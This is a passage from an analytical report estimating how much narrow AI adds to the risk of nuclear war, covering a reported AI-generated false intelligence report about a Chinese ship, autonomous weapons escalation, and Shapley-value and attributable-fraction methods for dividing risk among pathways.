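Officials do sometimes believe much cruder material. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel replied that the story was false, and the matter ended there, but the two countries were not in a crisis. A similar exchange between India and Pakistan, with troops already mobilised, would be more dangerous.

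Influence campaigns can work without fooling a leader. If a fabricated massacre enrages the public, the government may find it harder to back down, even after its analysts have identified the fake. Deepfakes could therefore plausibly prolong a crisis, though they are unlikely to cause a launch within half an hour.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an incident in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

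The report came from an analyst at the Pacific branch of US Special Operations Command, according to *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026). The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and its answer misidentified what was on board. The analyst had AI rewrite that answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Schuler notes that this familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence work.

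Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. Human review caught the error, but only at the last stage, after the report had passed through the system unchallenged.

The account rests on four anonymous sources. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

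The error may not be isolated. According to CNN's sources, as reported by Torres, AI tools have produced other false claims in intelligence work, and younger analysts tend to trust the tools uncritically. Military units use different tools and safety procedures, and they have no common standard for checking what the tools produce. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites an analyst who recommends the traditional remedy of comparing several sources. That would probably have caught this mistake if the other sources had not come from the same chatbot.

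### From a boarding to a nuclear war

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further than CNN's source, writing that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". Before that could happen, at least the following would have had to go wrong:

1. Nobody catches the error, and American forces board the ship.
2. The boarding kills people, or China treats it as an armed attack.
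3. China responds with force instead of protests or sanctions.
4. The United States hits back, and neither government stops the fighting while it is still small.
5. One side faces a disastrous defeat, fears for its nuclear forces or believes a false warning.
6. A leader orders a nuclear strike.
7. The other side retaliates, and the war grows until it kills millions.

Even the seventh step is far from extinction. The first step didn't happen, and a similar mistake in 1993 shows how the next two can fail to follow. American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China protested angrily but didn't fight. An armed boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous, because China's armed forces were far weaker in 1993 and China had agreed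 to the inspection. Intelligence services made this mistake without AI, so the estimate should include only the additional mistakes that AI causes.

A rough calculation can still connect such incidents to Guest's figure. By the median expert's answers in the 2024 survey, fighting between China and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year would about double the 5% risk of a nuclear catastrophe, adding roughly 5 percentage points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one mistaken boarding in 50 led to fighting on that scale:

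added chance of a catastrophe per mistaken boarding = 2% × 5% = 0.1%

Guest's 6% increase comes to about 0.3 percentage points on the experts' no-AI baseline of 5.4%, so three mistaken boardings in 30 years would account for all of it. If only one boarding in 500 led to serious fighting, it would take about 30 boardings. So "almost started a war" is a fair description only if a boarding was very likely to lead to fighting, and "almost started a nuclear war" isn't fair on any reasonable reading. But incidents that are a long way from nuclear war can still matter to a 30-year estimate if they keep happening.

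### Too much information

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the car-failure experiment, wrote *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) with Herbert Lin. They argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

Slovic has long studied psychic numbing, the failure of people's concern to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. An AI summary that gave expected deaths as one figure among many would not correct this blind spot. Too much information can also do harm, even when all of it is true. A president with 15 minutes can't read 50 accurate reports, and may miss the one that shows the alarm is false.

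AI could also relieve overload. According to a speaker on a Lawfare podcast, supporters argue that AI can pick out important signals faster than people can and offer a president possible responses in a decision that is otherwise nearly impossible. The speaker objects that automated systems caused several Cold War near misses, which ended safely because people stepped back. Those incidents show the value of leaving people time to doubt, but they don't show that AI filtering would fail, because the older systems filtered far less than AI could.

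Nobody has measured how much overload adds to nuclear risk. It most likely lowers the chance that someone catches an error. Officials had time to examine the evidence about the Chinese ship, but they might not have if ten equally urgent reports had arrived the same day.

### When autonomous weapons meet

Some weapons already choose their own targets. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to attack without a human operator. They also cite a UN report suggesting that a drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own. In 2025, Messmer still called lethal fully autonomous weapons a relatively remote possibility. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as fully autonomous. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles performs a much simpler task than a drone that searches a city for soldiers.

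Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could kill a million people by themselves in the near future, mainly because of the cost and number of drones required. The danger relevant to this estimate is that these weapons could start a war, or change the course of one, in which someone uses nuclear weapons.

Rapid escalation could begin with two opposing patrol drones, each programmed to fire if it detects an attack. One might wrongly classify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, the other side's machines would respond, and commanders would learn of the battle after it had spread. The War on the Rocks article mentions the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. Nobody can switch off both sides' weapons the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI,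 told Rodriguez that there are no good answers yet on how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

Wargames give mixed evidence:

- In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals respond to the loss of an aircraft. They showed more restraint when it was a drone than when it had a crew.
- *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Wong and colleagues, reports a game in which the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation.
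- *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Hoover Institution game about Taiwan in which an AI-enabled defensive system pushed a crisis towards all-out war. The crisis came from the game's script, so the exercise can't show how likely such a failure is.

The first two results are compatible. Losing a machine gives leaders less reason to take revenge than losing people does, but this helps only if they have time to decide. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, so the game didn't test what happens when machines also make the next move.

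### What recent wars show

Weapons under human control can also be slow to stop after a mistake. In December 2024 a US Navy cruiser shot down an American fighter jet after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recounts that the officer on watch went almost five minutes without ordering a ceasefire after the first report of the mistake. Autonomous weapons could do much more damage in that time.

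Guest's second scenario is a malfunction that kills many civilians. In February 2026 an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that didn't share information. The US military was using AI to select targets on a large scale in that war, but those findings don't establish that AI malfunctioned. The lack of a nuclear response is also weak evidence about the risk, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

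Fighting between nuclear-armed states is more relevant. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days in May 2025, then agreed to a ceasefire. Guest makes the general point that nuclear powers have fought each other without using nuclear weapons, and gives it as a reason for scepticism.

Guest's other reason is that autonomous weapons are most useful where communications are poor, which makes it hard for a battlefield clash to affect nuclear systems within seconds. This is a good objection to the scenario in which machines alone escalate from a drone clash to a nuclear launch. It is a weaker objection if the clash starts a war that people then escalate over several days.

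Neither reason deals with the third scenario, in which autonomous weapons leave one side so far behind in conventional war that it turns to nuclear weapons. Countries have relied on nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness before. NATO planned to use them against a larger Soviet army, and Pakistan developed short-range ones to offset India's conventional strength. In the RUSI simulations, nuclear use also tended to begin when a country was about to lose a regional war.

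Cheap drones can also help the weaker side, as they have helped Ukraine, and Maas and colleagues expect even imperfect AI to be especially disruptive when smaller militaries use it. The effect therefore depends on which side has better weapons and enough factories to replace them. If the stronger side has both, Guest's 5% share looks too low.

### Ranges for the two pathways

The largest component of the estimate for false information can be based on the illustrative 0.1% chance of nuclear war per mistaken boarding. One additional mistake of that severity in 30 years would increase the risk by about 2% of the experts' no-AI baseline. The other two components are judgments based on less evidence.

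| Source of the increase | Low end | One way to reach Guest's figure | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken operations due to AI errors | 1% (one in 60 years) | 4% (two in 30 years) | 9% (five in 30 years) |
| Tampered or distrusted warnings | About 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Deepfakes and influence campaigns | About 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Total | 1% | 6% | 15% |

A defensible range is an increase of 1% to 15%, or a relative risk of 1.01 to 1.15. The low end assumes that armed forces adopt common checks on AI-written intelligence and that nuclear warning systems stay well protected. The high end assumes that overload and tight deadlines let one serious error through every six years, and that AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders. Guest's 6% is reasonable, but honest mistakes now seem a better reason for it than the deliberate deception in Guest's examples.

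Suppose that half the risk of nuclear war without AI comes from conventional wars that escalate. If autonomous weapons raised that half by 1%, nuclear war would become 0.5% more likely. If they raised it by 10%, because faster fighting and one-sided defeats became more common, nuclear war would become 5% more likely. A defensible range is therefore 0.5% to 5%, or a relative risk of 1.005 to 1.05. Guest's 1.5% requires a 3% rise in the risk from conventional wars, which is plausible but makes little allowance for the danger that a losing government resorts to its nuclear weapons.

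## Dividing the increase among causes

The range for each of Guest's four pathways describes that pathway as if the other three didn't exist. In practice they would operate together, and some would make others worse. For example, a government that fears for its missiles will be quicker to believe a false warning, so a war that starts this way belongs to both pathways. The same problem arises in dividing today's total nuclear risk between AI and everything else.

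### AI against everything else

Williams and colleagues report polls in which the share of American adults who thought nuclear war was likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. ChatGPT came out between the two polls, but the first poll took place four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war continued throughout. Few people would attribute the increase to ChatGPT, but the two percentages alone don't rule it out as a cause.

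An estimate of the actual risk has the same problem. Even if everyone agreed that nuclear war had become more likely since 2015, we couldn't compare those years with a version of them that had the same wars and treaties but no AI. Comparing pairs of rival states doesn't help much either, because the states with the most to fear from each other also have the strongest reasons to buy military AI.

There are plenty of other suspects. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and its extension ran only until 5 February 2026. Several states are enlarging their arsenals, new missiles leave less time to respond, and better sensors threaten submarines with or without AI. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought a successor to New START would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, the same as for limits on high-risk AI in nuclear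 command. (Only 25 experts judged the treaty, compared with 94 for the AI limits.)

AI often adds to the risk through these other causes. SIPRI expects AI to worsen the destabilising effects of precision missiles, missile defences, cyberweapons and anti-satellite weapons. Its example is a state using AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

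Suppose that happened during a conventional war and led to a nuclear one. The AI, the shared satellite and the conventional war would each have been necessary for the nuclear war. Epidemiologists have a model for such cases. Kenneth Rothman proposed it in 1976, and *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, summarises it. In this model, a disease occurs when several "component causes" come together, none of which is sufficient by itself. A young woman's heart attack might need smoking, the contraceptive pill and other factors.

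If we divide responsibility for the satellite war equally among its causes, AI's share depends more on how we list the causes than on what AI did. With three causes, AI's share is a third. If we also list the political quarrel behind the conventional war, it falls to a quarter, and if we group all the causes other than AI as "everything else", it rises to half, even though the war is the same in each case.

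How much risk would disappear without AI depends on its role. If an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist, removing the system removes that danger. If it searches data from new underwater sensors, it increases a danger that the sensors created, and older software might have done some of the same work. Rivalry can also increase both the use of AI and the risk of war, even if AI adds nothing to that risk, because hostile states buy AI as they prepare for war.

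AI development and rivalry between states can also increase each other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe AI as a risk factor that magnifies existing dangers, and they worry that an AI arms race would make states less willing to cooperate or take safety precautions. SIPRI leaves open whether AI mainly creates new nuclear risks, worsens old ones or changes how escalation works.

An estimator can still calculate how much lower the risk would be without the AI pathways, as in Guest's comparison. But subtracting that percentage from 100% doesn't give the share due to politics or missiles, because removing those would prevent many of the same wars.

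### Two pathways that make each other worse

Dividing an increase among AI pathways is more manageable, because the total is already defined. Call the threat to retaliatory forces pathway A and false information pathway B, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the 30-year risk of nuclear war is:

- 10% with neither pathway
- 12% with A alone
- 11% with B alone
- 13.5% with both.

Separately, the two pathways add 2 and 1 percentage points to the risk, but together they add 3.5. The extra half point is the interaction, which comes from wars that require both pathways, such as one in which frightened leaders fire on a false warning that calmer leaders would have checked.

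If we measure each pathway's effect by adding it to a world with neither, we leave out the half point, and if we add it to a world that already has the other, we count the half point twice. The Shapley value averages each pathway's effect over every possible order of adding the pathways.

| Method | Points for A | Points for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each pathway first | 12 − 10 = 2 | 11 − 10 = 1 | 3, too little |
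| Add each pathway last | 13.5 − 11 = 2.5 | 13.5 − 12 = 1.5 | 4, too much |
| Shapley value | (2 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.25 | (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 | 3.5 |

Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. For any number of pathways, the formula is

share of a pathway = average, over all orders, of (risk just after the pathway joins − risk just before it joins)

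Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four conditions that only this formula satisfies. In terms of nuclear risk, they are:

- The shares add up to the total increase.
- A pathway that never changes the risk gets nothing.
- Two pathways with the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- Averaging two forecasters' probabilities also averages their shares.

The third condition requires A and B to split the half point equally, even though A is the larger pathway. The last condition is convenient for a panel of experts.

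Four pathways can be added in 24 different orders, and calculating their Shapley values requires 16 probabilities, one for each combination of pathways. Guest gave only the ratio between two of these, the risk with all four pathways and the risk with none.

An analyst can also leave the interaction undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives a weight to each combination of causes, and the weights add up to 100%. Here, this method would give 2 points to A alone, 1 to B alone and 0.5 to the two together. This is more informative than the Shapley value because it shows how much of the risk either of two policies could remove. But four pathways would require 15 entries, and few people could estimate them all.

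Pathways can overlap as well as reinforce each other. If AI-assisted hacking has already convinced leaders that their submarines are useless, drones that can find the submarines add little further fear. Suppose the risk with both pathways were 12.5% instead of 13.5%, an increase of 2.5 points over the risk with neither. Counting each pathway as if it were added first would give a total of 3 points, which is too much, and counting each as if it were added last would give only 2. The Shapley values would be 1.75 and 0.75 points.

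Whether A and B interact depends partly on the scale used. In the original example, A multiplies the risk by 1.2 and B by 1.1. If the two effects multiplied, the risk with both would be 13.2%, so someone who thinks in ratios would see an interaction of only 0.3 points. If A and B caused wars independently, the risk would be just under 13%, because a few of the 30-year periods would contain a war from each. An expert who says that two pathways "don't interact" should therefore say whether they mean that the effects multiply or that the pathways cause wars independently.

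### Why the fractions can exceed 100%

An attributable fraction is the share of the total risk that would disappear without one cause, so it is calculated as if that cause were added last. In the example, removing A would eliminate 2.5 of the 13.5 points, or 19%, and removing B would eliminate 11%. These fractions sum to 30%, but removing both causes would eliminate only 26% of the risk.

With more causes, or causes that depend more on each other, the sum can exceed 100%. Levine explains that removing any one of a set of joint causes would prevent the same case of disease, so the case is counted once for each cause in the set. The satellite war has three necessary causes, each with a fraction of 100%, so the sum is 300%.

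Statistically adjusting each cause's share for the other causes doesn't necessarily make the shares add up to their combined share. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, describe a study of a childhood brain tumour with two risk factors, birthweight and the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat. Together they accounted for 79% of cases. After adjusting each factor for the other, the researchers got 56% for birthweight and 52% for lunch meat, or 108% in all.

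The 2024 nuclear survey's questions about events by 2030 produce a similar result. If an event has probability p and multiplies the forecast of a catastrophe by r, the share of the risk that would vanish if the event couldn't happen is

share = p(r − 1) / (1 − p)

| Event by 2030 | Probability, median expert | Change in forecast | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3× | 43% |
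| Russia fights a NATO member other than the United States | 10% | 3× | 22% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5× | 17% |
| Russia fights the United States | 5% | 3.1× | 11% |
| India fights Pakistan | 20% | 1.4× | 10% |
| China fights the United States | 10% | 1.8× | 9% |
| North Korea fights South Korea | 8% | 1.6× | 5% |
| North Korea fights the United States | 4% | 1.7× | 3% |
| **Sum** | | | **120%** |

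("Fights" means that the conflict causes 500 military deaths.) The eight events account for 120% of the risk, even though they leave out everything that might go wrong between 2030 and 2045. Some of the events overlap. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan and fighting between China and the United States would often be the same war, and a war between Russia and NATO could involve both the United States and its allies. The medians also come from different groups of experts, and the changes in forecasts aren't purely causal effects.

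By contrast, the median participant wouldn't change the forecast at all if missile submarines became more detectable. The typical participant therefore seems to have been far more worried about Taiwan than about submarines. AI could still be important, because it could help cause a war over Taiwan or make one more likely to turn nuclear, and the 43% already includes that risk.

A simple arithmetic mistake can also keep fractions from adding up correctly. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Calculating the two fractions separately gives 17% and 37.5%, a total of 54%, but the correct combined figure is 44%. Each separate calculation assumes that everyone without that exposure has the normal risk, so it underestimates the total number of cases.

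Guest's estimate is easy to divide incorrectly. The four pathways raise the risk by 13.5%, 9%, 6% and 1.5%, which takes it from a baseline of 100 to 130. Calculating each pathway's attributable fraction as if it were the only pathway gives a total of 27% instead of the correct 23%. Dividing each increase by 130 avoids this error.

Levine goes further and objects to dividing up causes at all. She cites a 1978 paper by Kempthorne, who argued that when several factors jointly determine an outcome, assigning each a percentage is meaningless. This seems right about AI's share of all nuclear risk, but it is too strong for the four pathways, because the amount that would vanish without one of them is meaningful, even if nobody can measure it well. The objection does apply to the Shapley value, which is a fair way to summarise a total but doesn't predict what an intervention would achieve. In the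 example, eliminating A removes either 2 or 2.5 points, depending on whether B is still there, so no policy removes exactly 2.25.

### When one pathway feeds another

In the Rethink Priorities post, Guest asks whether nuclear weapons might become so vulnerable that states would consider autonomous launch platforms worth the risk. If so, part of the danger from delegated launch should be attributed to the threat to retaliatory forces. The *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargame provides some experimental support, since its players were more inclined to delegate or automate launches when their own command systems were vulnerable.

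Epidemiologists often deal with causes that come in sequence. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) uses the example of diet, blood pressure and disease. Improving people's diets prevents some disease directly and also lowers blood pressure. A blood-pressure drug then has less disease to prevent, because some people are already healthy and fewer have high blood pressure.

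We can treat the nuclear case the same way. On the illustrative 10% baseline, Guest's figures give 1.35 points to the threat to retaliatory forces and 0.90 to delegated launch. Suppose that 40% of the risk from delegated launch, or 0.36 points, exists only because states fear losing their retaliatory forces. The direct effect of the threat is then 1.35 points, and its total effect is 1.71 points, including the risk from the delegation it causes.

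| Order of removal | Points for threat to forces | Points for delegated launch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to forces removed first | 1.71 | 0.54 | 2.25 |
| Delegated launch removed first | 1.35 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.53 | 0.72 | 2.25 |

Ferguson and colleagues point out that changing the order changes the shares but not their sum. The last row is the Shapley value. Eide and Gefeller introduced the same calculation into epidemiology in 1995 as the "average attributable fraction".

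Frye and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley value that uses only some of the orders, so that the user can favour either root causes or immediate ones. They tested it on a neural network that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When the researchers put root causes first, using the same network and data, sex had the largest value of any factor, because it helped predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which helped predict income.

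Mason and Tu also prefer to follow the causal sequence. They quote a criticism that averaging over all orders is unrealistic because it involves removing one risk factor completely while leaving the others unchanged. The criticism is weaker here, because both orders in the table correspond to policies that someone might pursue. For example, states could agree to keep machines out of launch decisions while still worrying about their submarines.

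A funder needs to know how much risk a project would remove from the world as it is. A project that protects retaliatory forces could remove at most 1.71 points, the total effect. One that prevents delegated launch could remove at most 0.90 points, including the risk from delegation that fear would have caused. Neither maximum is the Shapley value for the cause that the project addresses.

The two figures add up to 2.61 points, but the projects together could remove only 2.25, so adding the figures would overstate the benefit of funding both. If the first project succeeds completely, the second can remove at most another 0.54 points. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* recommends this kind of step-by-step calculation when interventions will be introduced one at a time.

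Ferguson and colleagues note that "removing" a risk factor means comparing the world with one in which the factor was never there. A funder can act only from now on, and a factor's effects can persist after it is gone. The American posture of launching under attack, for example, has outlasted the 1970s scare that produced it. Similarly, if a state has already delegated launch authority because it feared for its submarines, making the submarines safe again might not reverse the decision. A project that comes too late would then remove at most the direct effect.

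The effect of removing a cause also depends on how it is removed. Levine makes this point about obesity, where persuading people to exercise would affect mortality very differently from widespread liposuction. A state could protect its ability to retaliate with decoys, an agreement not to track submarines, or several hundred more warheads. Building more warheads might reduce fear at home while increasing it abroad, so the 1.71 points can't apply equally to all three.

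### How experts divided the effect of six policies

Forecasters' estimates for the parts of a problem don't always match their estimates for the whole. The 2024 survey asked how much each of six policies would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and then how much all six together would reduce it.

| Policy | Reduction, median expert | Reduction, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% |
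| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% |
| Reviews by every nuclear state of how its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% |
| End to the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% |
| Ban on producing new plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| Sum of the six | 94% | 43% |
| Combined reduction if the effects multiply | 65% | 36% |
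| **Answer for all six together** | **50%** | **42%** |

Multiplying the experts' answers is more sensible than adding them, because each policy can reduce only the risk that the others leave. Adding them would mean that six fairly modest policies nearly eliminate the risk. But even multiplying gives a reduction well above the 50% that the median expert gave for the whole bundle. The superforecasters look much more consistent, since their answers for the separate policies add up to 43% and their answer for the whole bundle was 42%.

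However, these are medians, and multiplying the medians for single policies can understate or overstate the median for the bundle, even when every forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose each of three forecasters thinks that a different one of three policies would halve the risk and that the other two would do nothing. The median effect of every policy is then zero, although all three forecasters agree that the bundle would halve the risk. If each forecaster instead thinks that two of the policies would halve the risk, with a different pair for each person, the medians multiply to a reduction of 88%, while everyone's answer for the bundle is 75%.

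The survey contains a better test. Williams and colleagues averaged each participant's estimates for five of the policies, leaving out the one on sole authority. The median expert's average was a 25% reduction, and the median superforecaster's was 18%. Averaging the published medians for the same five policies gives only 17% and 8%, so the medians in the table understate the effect a typical participant expected from the policies.

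Five policies with an average reduction of 25% cut the risk by at least 76% if their effects multiply. With an average of 18%, they cut it by at least 63%. Both results are far above the answers for the full bundle, which were 50% and 42%. **In both groups, then, the parts come to more than the whole, and the superforecasters' apparent consistency was probably a coincidence.**

This doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because a crisis network and a review of false alarms might prevent some of the same wars, in which case the bundle should reduce the risk by less than the product implies. But some participants did contradict themselves. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants, for instance because someone expected a lower risk both if an event happened and if it didn't. The shares people assign also depend on how a list divides the possibilities,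 as the car-failure experiment showed.

The median expert thought the policy on AI alone would reduce the risk by 20%. Scaling the experts' six figures down in proportion, so that they add up to 50%, lowers this to about 11%. The superforecasters' figure for the same policy is 7%, and scaling barely changes it.

A survey about AI pathways could avoid some of these problems by asking each participant for the total as well as the parts, and calculating each person's shares separately. It should report the mean shares, which add up to 100%, unlike medians. Williams and colleagues did this when they asked how likely each of several rivalries was to cause a catastrophe.

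### Guest's split under each rule

Guest's four increases add up to 30%. If each describes what a pathway would do alone, and the effects multiply, the total becomes

1.135 × 1.09 × 1.06 × 1.015 ≈ 1.33

or an increase of 33%. The next table divides this total by each rule. The last row starts from the Shapley values and assumes, as before, that fear for retaliatory forces causes 40% of the delegation risk.

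| Rule | Second-strike capability | Delegated launch | Degraded information | Autonomous weapons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's split | 45% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Each pathway added first | 41% | 27% | 18% | 5% | 91% |
| Each pathway added last | 48% | 33% | 23% | 6% | 110% |
| Shapley value | 44% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Root cause credited for its later effects | 56% | 18% | 20% | 5% | 100% |

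(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The Shapley values are almost identical to Guest's split, so the choice between adding first, adding last and averaging makes little difference as long as the pathways are small and their effects multiply. Crediting the root cause matters more, because it moves 12 percentage points from delegated launch to second-strike capability. The size of that shift depends on the 40% guess.

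The inputs are much less certain than the rule. The evidence supports increases of 1–25% for second-strike capability, 1–20% for AI in nuclear command, 1–15% for false information and 0.5–5% for autonomous weapons. Because the top of each range is at least ten times the bottom, a reasonable middle value is the geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), which gives increases of 5%, 4.5%, 3.9% and 1.6%. The shares below are all Shapley values.

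| Inputs | Second-strike capability | Delegated launch | Degraded information | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's figures | 44% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle of each range | 33% | 30% | 26% | 11% |
| All at the low end | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| All at the high end | 37% | 31% | 24% | 8% |
| One pathway varied, the others in the middle | 9–70% | 9–64% | 8–56% | 4–27% |

The split stays fairly even when all four pathways are at the low end or all are at the high end. Someone who thinks AI is generally dangerous and someone who doesn't would likely disagree in this way. The shares change much more when a single pathway is larger or smaller than expected relative to the others. Second-strike capability can then account for 9% to 70% of the increase.

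The order rule also matters more when the effects are large. With every pathway at the high end, second-strike capability accounts for 31% of the increase if each pathway is added first and 45% if each is added last.

With middle values, second-strike capability is only slightly ahead of delegated launch, and the evidence doesn't really support ranking one above the other. If fear of losing retaliatory forces also causes 40% of the delegation risk, the share for second-strike capability rises to 45%. This matches Guest's figure, but 12 points of it come from launches that Guest counted under delegation. Autonomous weapons rank last with middle values, but they tie with second-strike capability for first if they are at the top of their range and the other pathways stay in the middle.

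## Testing the estimate and revising it

No event can directly show whether Guest's 30% is right. But researchers have scored older forecasts about nuclear weapons and newer ones about AI, and their results suggest which parts of the estimate deserve more trust.

### Long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. About a third of each group were experts on nuclear weapons.

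The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Result, all periods combined | Experts on the topic | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, new nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |
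| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, new nuclear powers | 23% | 45% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, borders and secession | 24% | 27% |

In forecasts over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear experts even beat a rule based on how often countries actually went on to become nuclear powers. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while there are fewer reliable principles for predicting when a border will move. But the evidence is thin, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

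If the same pattern holds for AI, experts' views on whether AI can expose submarines deserve more weight than their views on how a frightened leader would react. Whether AI can expose submarines is partly an engineering question, while predicting a leader's reaction is closer to predicting a secession. Guest's largest pathway depends on both the exposure and the reaction.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. The nuclear experts' average was 11% and the others' was 18%. No war occurred, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a single run of history whether the annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war was 28%.

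### Forecasts about AI

The XPT, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, offers a more recent test. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

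This wasn't the first such miss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57%, but it rose to 67.5%.

Guest did most of the reading in early 2022, and the largest nuclear survey dates from 2024, so both probably relied on expectations about AI that were too low. Raising the estimate for every pathway would be a mistake, though, because XPT participants were too optimistic about technologies that require a lot of new equipment. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Software that helps hackers may therefore arrive sooner than forecasters expected, while a network of sensors that can track submarines across an ocean may not.

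Faster progress also leaves less time for narrow AI to add to the risk before transformative AI arrives. If the median time to its arrival is three years, Guest's pathways add less than half a percentage point to the illustrative 10% baseline before it arrives. Doubling the strength of every pathway would still keep the total increase below one point.

The XPT doesn't settle whose nuclear forecasts to trust either. Its AI specialists forecast AI questions more accurately than superforecasters did, but the experts in the 2024 survey specialised in nuclear risk. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so short-term accuracy is little help in choosing between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts'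 5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

### Mean, median and range

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI has no effect on the risk of nuclear war, a 40% chance that it multiplies the risk by 1.2, and a 20% chance that it multiplies the risk by 2.5. The median is 1.2, and the mean is

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.38

The median increase is 20% and the mean increase is 38%. The worst case has a one-in-five chance but contributes 30 of the mean's 38 percentage points.

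The worst case also largely determines how the increase is divided among its causes. Suppose second-strike capability accounts for 30% of the increase in the moderate case. Its share of the mean increase is 62% if it accounts for 70% of the increase in the worst case, but 14% if it accounts for only 10%. An estimator who considers only the moderate case would put the share at 30% in both situations.

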